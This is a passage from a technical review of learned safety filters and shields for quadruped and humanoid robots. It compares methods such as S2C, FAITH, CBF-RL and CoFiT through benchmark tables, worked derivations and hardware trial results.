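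| Method | Wins, symmetric | Safe, symmetric | Wins, asymmetric | Safe, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination, filter added | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Penalty, filter added | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
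| Constrained policy optimisation, filter added | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Lagrangian, filter added | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training made every baseline safer but changed no baseline's win rate by more than 7.4 percentage points. In the asymmetric game, it lowered the win rates of three of the four baselines by up to 22 points. S2C used the same filter and won far more often in both games, so the filter's strictness cannot explain the baselines' poor results. The baseline policies had not learned to play with the filter and kept proposing actions that it had to correct.

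Wu and colleagues estimated exploitability in the symmetric game, whose value is zero. For each trained policy, they found the strongest opponent among the methods tested and subtracted that opponent's loss rate from its win rate. The average was 0.11 for S2C and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the baselines. These figures are lower bounds, because an opponent trained to beat S2C might do better.

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which would have prevented every constraint violation in the experiment. S2C's learned filter kept the robot safe in only 90 per cent of games, and its barrier condition may also have blocked some safe actions. Wu and colleagues leave open how close to an equilibrium the players get when the filter is imperfect.

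### Against a human

In the hardware tests, a Go2 played the asymmetric game against a person. The robot played ten trials in each role with S2C and with each of the four unfiltered baselines, 100 in all. The table gives counts out of ten trials.

| Method | Touchdowns as attacker | Safe as attacker | Line held as defender | Safe as defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
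| Penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last method was perfectly safe as a defender only because it walked across the field without challenging the attacker. S2C had the most successes in both roles, although the person reached higher speeds against it than against any other method. It beat early termination by only two trials in one role and one in the other, which could easily be chance. The robot never played with a filter added after training, so we can't tell from these trials how much of the benefit came from training with the filter and how much from having it during play.

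### Agile But Safe and its successors

An earlier quadruped used a shield that met neither of the theorem's main conditions. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an agile policy for a Unitree Go1 to run to a goal among obstacles, at up to 3.1 metres per second on the real robot. They then recorded 200,000 simulated episodes and trained a network to predict whether this policy would reach the goal without a collision. When the network predicts failure, the shield searches the velocities that the network rates as safe for the one that brings the robot closest to the goal, and a recovery policy carries it out.

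The network predicts what the agile policy will do rather than what the best possible controller could do, so the shield may step in while the robot could still safely continue. The shield is therefore not perfect. The agile policy also trained without the shield.

In simulation, with obstacles packed more densely than in most of the training, the shield mainly turned collisions into timeouts:

| Method | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed in successful runs |
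|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| With shield | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Lagrangian PPO | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The shielded robot was safer and much faster than the Lagrangian one. On each of three real courses, it succeeded in at least nine of ten runs. He et al. note that the robot can get stuck among dense obstacles, and that an obstacle moving faster than the recovery policy can still hit it.

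Some later work also leaves the task policy unchanged. *Shield-Loco* (2026) adds a predictive filter to a finished walking policy on a Go2. The filter plans five footsteps ahead, about three times a second.

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *REASAN*, first trained a shield that turns any velocity command into a safe one, then trained a navigation policy with the shield running. In a simulated maze, the shield alone reached the goal in 1.1 per cent of runs, while the shield and policy together reached it in 95.2 per cent. A real Go2 had no collisions in four tests lasting three to four and a half minutes each, but the system could not detect obstacles only 30 centimetres high.

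In *SEA-Nav*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a barrier filter inside the policy and trained both together with PPO. In their hardest simulated rooms, the robot succeeded in 90 per cent of trials, compared with 74 per cent when trained without the filter. Agile But Safe, which they retrained in the same environments, succeeded in 45 per cent.

On four real courses with passages as narrow as 60 centimetres, SEA-Nav succeeded in 39 of 40 trials and Agile But Safe in 21. Agile But Safe was faster in the two smaller arenas, averaging 2.1 and 1.7 metres per second against SEA-Nav's 1.6 and 1.5. SEA-Nav's filter has no formal guarantee, and the robot touched an obstacle in five of its 40 trials.

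## A humanoid that keeps clear of people

The theorem by Oh and colleagues covers only states from which the agent can stay safe. A hard push can put a humanoid robot outside those states, where it will hit the person beside it whatever it does next. No action is then safe, so projection onto the safe actions is undefined. *FAITH*, published in October 2026 by researchers at MIT and Amazon, presents a model-free filter that also works in this situation. The researchers tested it on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints.

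### Predicting the worst future harm

FAITH measures safety with a harm function h(s), which is positive during a violation and otherwise zero or negative. For the humanoid, h is the greatest depth to which any part of its body enters a protected region, such as the space a person occupies. A fall does not count as harm if the robot stays outside the region.

Like the critic in *Safety with Agency*, the safety critic assumes the safest possible behaviour after action a, but it estimates peak harm, the highest value that h will reach:

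Q_h(s, a) = max{ h(s), min Q_h(s′, a′) }.

An action is safe if this value is zero or below. Suppose the robot is 0.3 metres from the region. If it can stop a stumble 0.1 metres short of the region, Q_h is −0.1. If it can't avoid entering the region by at least 0.05 metres, Q_h is 0.05, and the action is unsafe even though the robot is still outside the region.

The minimum runs over all combinations of 29 joint commands, which are far too many to compare. A second network, the backup actor, therefore learns to output the action with the lowest Q_h. The critic's training target is

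(1 − γ_h) · h(s) + γ_h · max{ h(s), Q_h(s′, backup action) }.

As with other safety critics, the discount factor γ_h gives distant violations less weight. Suppose the robot stays 0.5 metres clear for k steps and then enters the region by 0.1 metres. Its discounted value is −0.5 + 0.6γ_hᵏ. With γ_h = 0.99, this is negative, as it would be for a safe state, if the violation is at least 19 steps away (0.38 seconds at the robot's 50 steps per second). The filter can offset part of this error with a safety margin δ.

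### Correcting the action in one pass

The filter is a third network. Like SMAC's modulator, it adds a correction to the proposed action and clips the result to the permitted range. Its training minimises

‖ã − a‖² + λ · max(0, Q_h(s, ã) + δ).

The harm term is zero for safe actions, so an ideal filter leaves them unchanged, whereas SMAC also corrects some safe proposals.

The safety weight λ has to be large enough, or the filter can still execute an unsafe action. Suppose there is one action component, the predicted harm is 2ã − 1, δ is zero, and the policy proposes 0.9. Actions up to 0.5 are then safe. With λ = 0.1, the filter executes 0.8, which is still unsafe. With λ of 0.4 or more, it executes 0.5, the nearest safe action.

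On the robot, each step needs only one pass through the task policy and one through the filter. The researchers also tried using the critic to search 1,025 random actions whenever a proposed action was unsafe. This took 18 times as long, and on a simulated car it reduced the share of safe episodes from 100 to 96.9 per cent.

PPO trains the task policy on reward alone, with the filter active. As the policy becomes safer, the critic has fewer violations to learn from. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error bound for estimates of which states are safe grows as the share of violations falls. FAITH therefore keeps old violations in a large memory and sometimes lets the backup actor control the robot, using these runs to train the critic but not for PPO.

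### When no safe action exists

If every action is unsafe, the harm term applies to all of them, and the filter weighs predicted harm against the size of the correction. A larger λ moves the result closer to the least harmful action. The bound is

excess harm ≤ D²/λ,

where excess harm is the difference from the lowest predicted harm available, and D is the largest distance between any two possible actions.

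The proof compares the filter's action ã with the least harmful action a*. Because ã minimises the loss, its loss cannot exceed that of a*. Rearranging this gives

Q_h(s, ã) − Q_h(s, a*) ≤ (‖a* − a‖² − ‖ã − a‖²)/λ,

and the right-hand side is at most D²/λ.

Suppose an action ã ranges from −1 to 1, its predicted harm is 0.3 + 0.1ã, and the policy proposes 0.5. The least harmful action is −1, with a predicted harm of 0.2.

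| λ | Executed action | Predicted harm | Excess harm | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 30 | −1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.13 |

The bound weakens as the number of joints grows. If each of 29 joint commands ranged from −1 to 1, D² would be 116, and λ would have to be 1,160 to guarantee an excess of at most 0.1. The bound also assumes that the filter minimises its loss exactly. Even then, the bound limits only the harm the critic predicts, which may differ from the real harm.

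### Tests with a known best answer

The researchers first tested FAITH on a double integrator, a point that had to stay within 1 unit of the centre but earned the most reward 2 units away. The best safe return was known exactly (−219.4). FAITH earned −220.6, with no violations from any start where safety was possible, so learning and the filter's strictness together reduced the return by about 0.6 per cent.

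In 350 of the 4,096 test episodes, the point started too fast to stop in time. FAITH braked fully, and its average peak harm of 0.150 matched the theoretical minimum.

The researchers then changed parts of the method for both the humanoid and a simulated car that earned reward for driving in a circle. Each result is an average over three training runs.

| Version | Return, double integrator | Safe | Return, car | Safe |
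|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH | −220.6 | 100% | 19.20 | 100% |
| Policy not trained through the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% | 8.96 | 98.4% |
| No runs by the backup actor | −221.6 | 83.9% | 18.17 | 97.7% |
| Quarter of the safety weight | −208.2 | 0.01% | 18.98 | 95.3% |
| Half the safety weight | −220.5 | 99.99% | 18.50 | 99.5% |
| Double the safety weight | −221.4 | 100% | 17.92 | 100% |

Training the policy through the filter mattered most for reward. Without this training, the car lost more than half its return. A new policy trained through FAITH's finished filter earned 18.46, so the policy and the filter do not have to learn together.

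On the double integrator, cutting the safety weight λ to a quarter removed almost all safety. The return rose above the best safe return, which is possible only by breaking the limit. Near the limit, the filter has to turn full acceleration into full braking, but a single step changes the predicted harm only slightly. With a small λ, the penalty for such a large correction probably outweighs the reduction in predicted harm. The car was less sensitive to λ, so engineers would have to check the weight for each task.

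### Walking near people and being pushed

In simulation, the humanoid had to follow velocity commands near protected regions, which it detected with a laser scanner. It started at rest in the walking task and was pushed at the start of each episode in the pushing task.

For comparison, the researchers took a policy trained without a filter and corrected its velocity commands with a simple barrier function. The function treats the robot as a disc that can change velocity instantly, and limits its approach speed to α times its distance from the region. With α = 0, the robot is not allowed to approach at all.

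| Filter | Safe, walking | Return, walking | Safe, pushed | Return, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 |
| Barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| Barrier, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

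In the walking task, FAITH kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return. Part of the 3 per cent loss comes from the constraint itself, since the robot has to deviate from any command to walk into a person. The simple barrier with α = 1 came close to FAITH in this task, although it needs no training and FAITH needs three additional networks. It earned practically the same return and had 12 unsafe episodes out of 4,096, compared with FAITH's two.

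In the pushing task, FAITH was the safest method, but its reward was 31 per cent lower than the strictest barrier's. The researchers explain that the robot gives up its balance to stay clear of the protected region. Falling lowers the reward but does not count as harm, so the filter allows a fall whenever staying upright would take the robot into the region. The reward also penalises impacts, especially on the head and hands, so the robot learns to land on sturdier parts.

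The loss of reward is clear, but the gain in safety is uncertain. FAITH's lead of 0.93 percentage points is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. In the episodes where every method failed, FAITH's average peak harm was 0.153, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 for the barriers. This group contains at most 596 episodes, and harm varied so widely among them that this difference could also be due to chance. The evidence that FAITH minimises unavoidable harm is therefore much stronger for the double integrator than for the humanoid.

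The researchers also ran FAITH on a real G1, with boxes marking the protected region. The robot recovered its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. These trials were qualitative, with no count of violations. The protected regions were flat shapes extended upwards without limit, and the tests did not measure how badly an impact would injure someone.

A learned filter can also correct the velocity command and leave the joints to an existing walking controller. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes one that uses camera images and laser scans. Collisions were least frequent when the filter used both. It also ran on a physical G1 robot after fine-tuning on recordings from that robot.

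### Removing the filter after training

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL to work without its barrier filter after training because a humanoid has limited computing power and noisy position estimates can make a filter unreliable. During training, the filter uses a closed-form correction like the safety layer's, and a penalty discourages proposed actions that need correcting.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each part in a simple navigation task with 1,000 random test environments.

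| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, a policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had one. The drone's return collapsed similarly when its filter was removed. The penalty accounts for nearly all of CBF-RL's success without a filter, since adding the filter in training gained only 0.8 percentage points. The training filter helped more when the motion was noisy, raising success from 87.6 per cent with the penalty alone to 91.7 per cent with both. But even the best policy failed about seven times as often when run without the filter as with it.

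On a real G1, the CBF-RL policy steered around obstacles even when the operator's command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs with 30-centimetre-high steps, where a policy trained without the barrier stumbled. Yang and colleagues show individual runs but give no success rates.

*PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026), a newer study by the same group, reports how many trials it ran. The researchers trained a G1 to dodge balls that reached it in about 0.6 seconds. They compared a lighter barrier penalty, based on how fast the ball approaches each part of the body, with a stricter barrier that corrects joint velocities. The table gives success rates in simulation when the robot had to walk back to its place between throws.

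| Method | Fixed camera | Exact ball position |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 86% | 96% |
| Light barrier, no filter in use | 89% | 93% |
| Strict barrier, no filter in use | 76% | 95% |
| Strict barrier, filter in use | 90% | 98% |

Removing the strict filter lowered performance by 14 percentage points when the policy relied on the camera, but by only 3 when it received the ball's exact position. The researchers suggest that a policy cannot learn to follow a barrier without accurate enough information about the danger. Because the filter always used the exact position, which the real robot did not have, they ran the hardware test with the light barrier and no filter. The robot dodged 19 of 20 balls, but with so few throws, the true success rate could be as low as about 75 per cent.

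Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *DODGER* that a policy whose actions are always filtered in training never experiences the consequences of its own mistakes. Their method executes the policy's proposed action and uses the filtered one only to calculate a penalty. In simulation, a G1 had to cross an area with 20 obstacles moving at up to 0.6 metres per second. DODGER reached a 95 per cent success rate after 114 million steps, while an adapted version of CBF-RL reached 72.3 per cent after 600 million. With obstacle speeds of up to 0.8 metres per second, DODGER again reached 95 per cent, but the adapted CBF-RL ended at 0.4 per cent.

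Most of that last gap, however, arose because the adapted CBF-RL added up penalties for all nearby obstacles. When Park and colleagues penalised only the most dangerous one, CBF-RL's success rate rose from 0.4 to 88.5 per cent, even though it still executed filtered actions. DODGER also uses a different critic, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of executing unfiltered actions. In a demonstration, a real G1 reached its goal among five moving pedestrians without a collision. It briefly violated the barrier condition, partly because its sensors measured the pedestrians' motion inaccurately.

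### Teaching the robot to work with its filter

Some constraints, such as a new obstacle in a kitchen, appear only after training, and a policy without a filter cannot be expected to satisfy them. Constraints known in advance can also need a filter. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that a policy trained to copy human movements let the robot's arms collide with each other, sometimes even when the movement it was copying was safe.

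Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, therefore keep a barrier filter on and fine-tune the policy to work with it. Their method, CoFiT, penalizes the policy when the filter corrects its actions. It also gives the policy what the filter has already calculated about the nearest constraint: how close it is, how fast the robot is approaching it, and which changes to the action would help. They tested two existing policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, in simulated scenes with obstacles. The table shows the percentage of time in violation, with the filter on in every test.

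| Fine-tuning | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| With the filter | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| With the filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| CoFiT | 1.7% | 11.3% |

Giving the policy information about the constraint helped more than penalties did, especially for TWIST2. This fits the dodgeball result, since a policy cannot learn from a penalty to avoid something it has no information about.

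Training with CoFiT's filter increased position error much more for SONIC than for TWIST2. TWIST2's average error was 4.3 centimetres with CoFiT and 4.1 after fine-tuning without the filter. SONIC's rose from 7.1 to 13.1 centimetres, mostly because of training with the filter. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the obstacles could block the movement the robot was supposed to copy.

The violations in the table occurred with the filter on, partly because the filter is allowed to relax its constraints when it cannot satisfy them all. When it does, it penalises the total relaxation at the current step, whereas FAITH's filter is designed to reduce the worst harm over the whole future. Mohnot and colleagues therefore do not claim an unconditional guarantee.

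When a real G1 reached towards a basketball, the TWIST2 policy fine-tuned without the filter made it thrash so violently that operators had to stop five of ten trials. With CoFiT they stopped none, and time in violation fell from 46.9 to 8.1 per cent. SONIC needed no emergency stops with either kind of training. CoFiT reduced its time in violation from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent but raised its position error from 5.5 to 12.2 centimetres.
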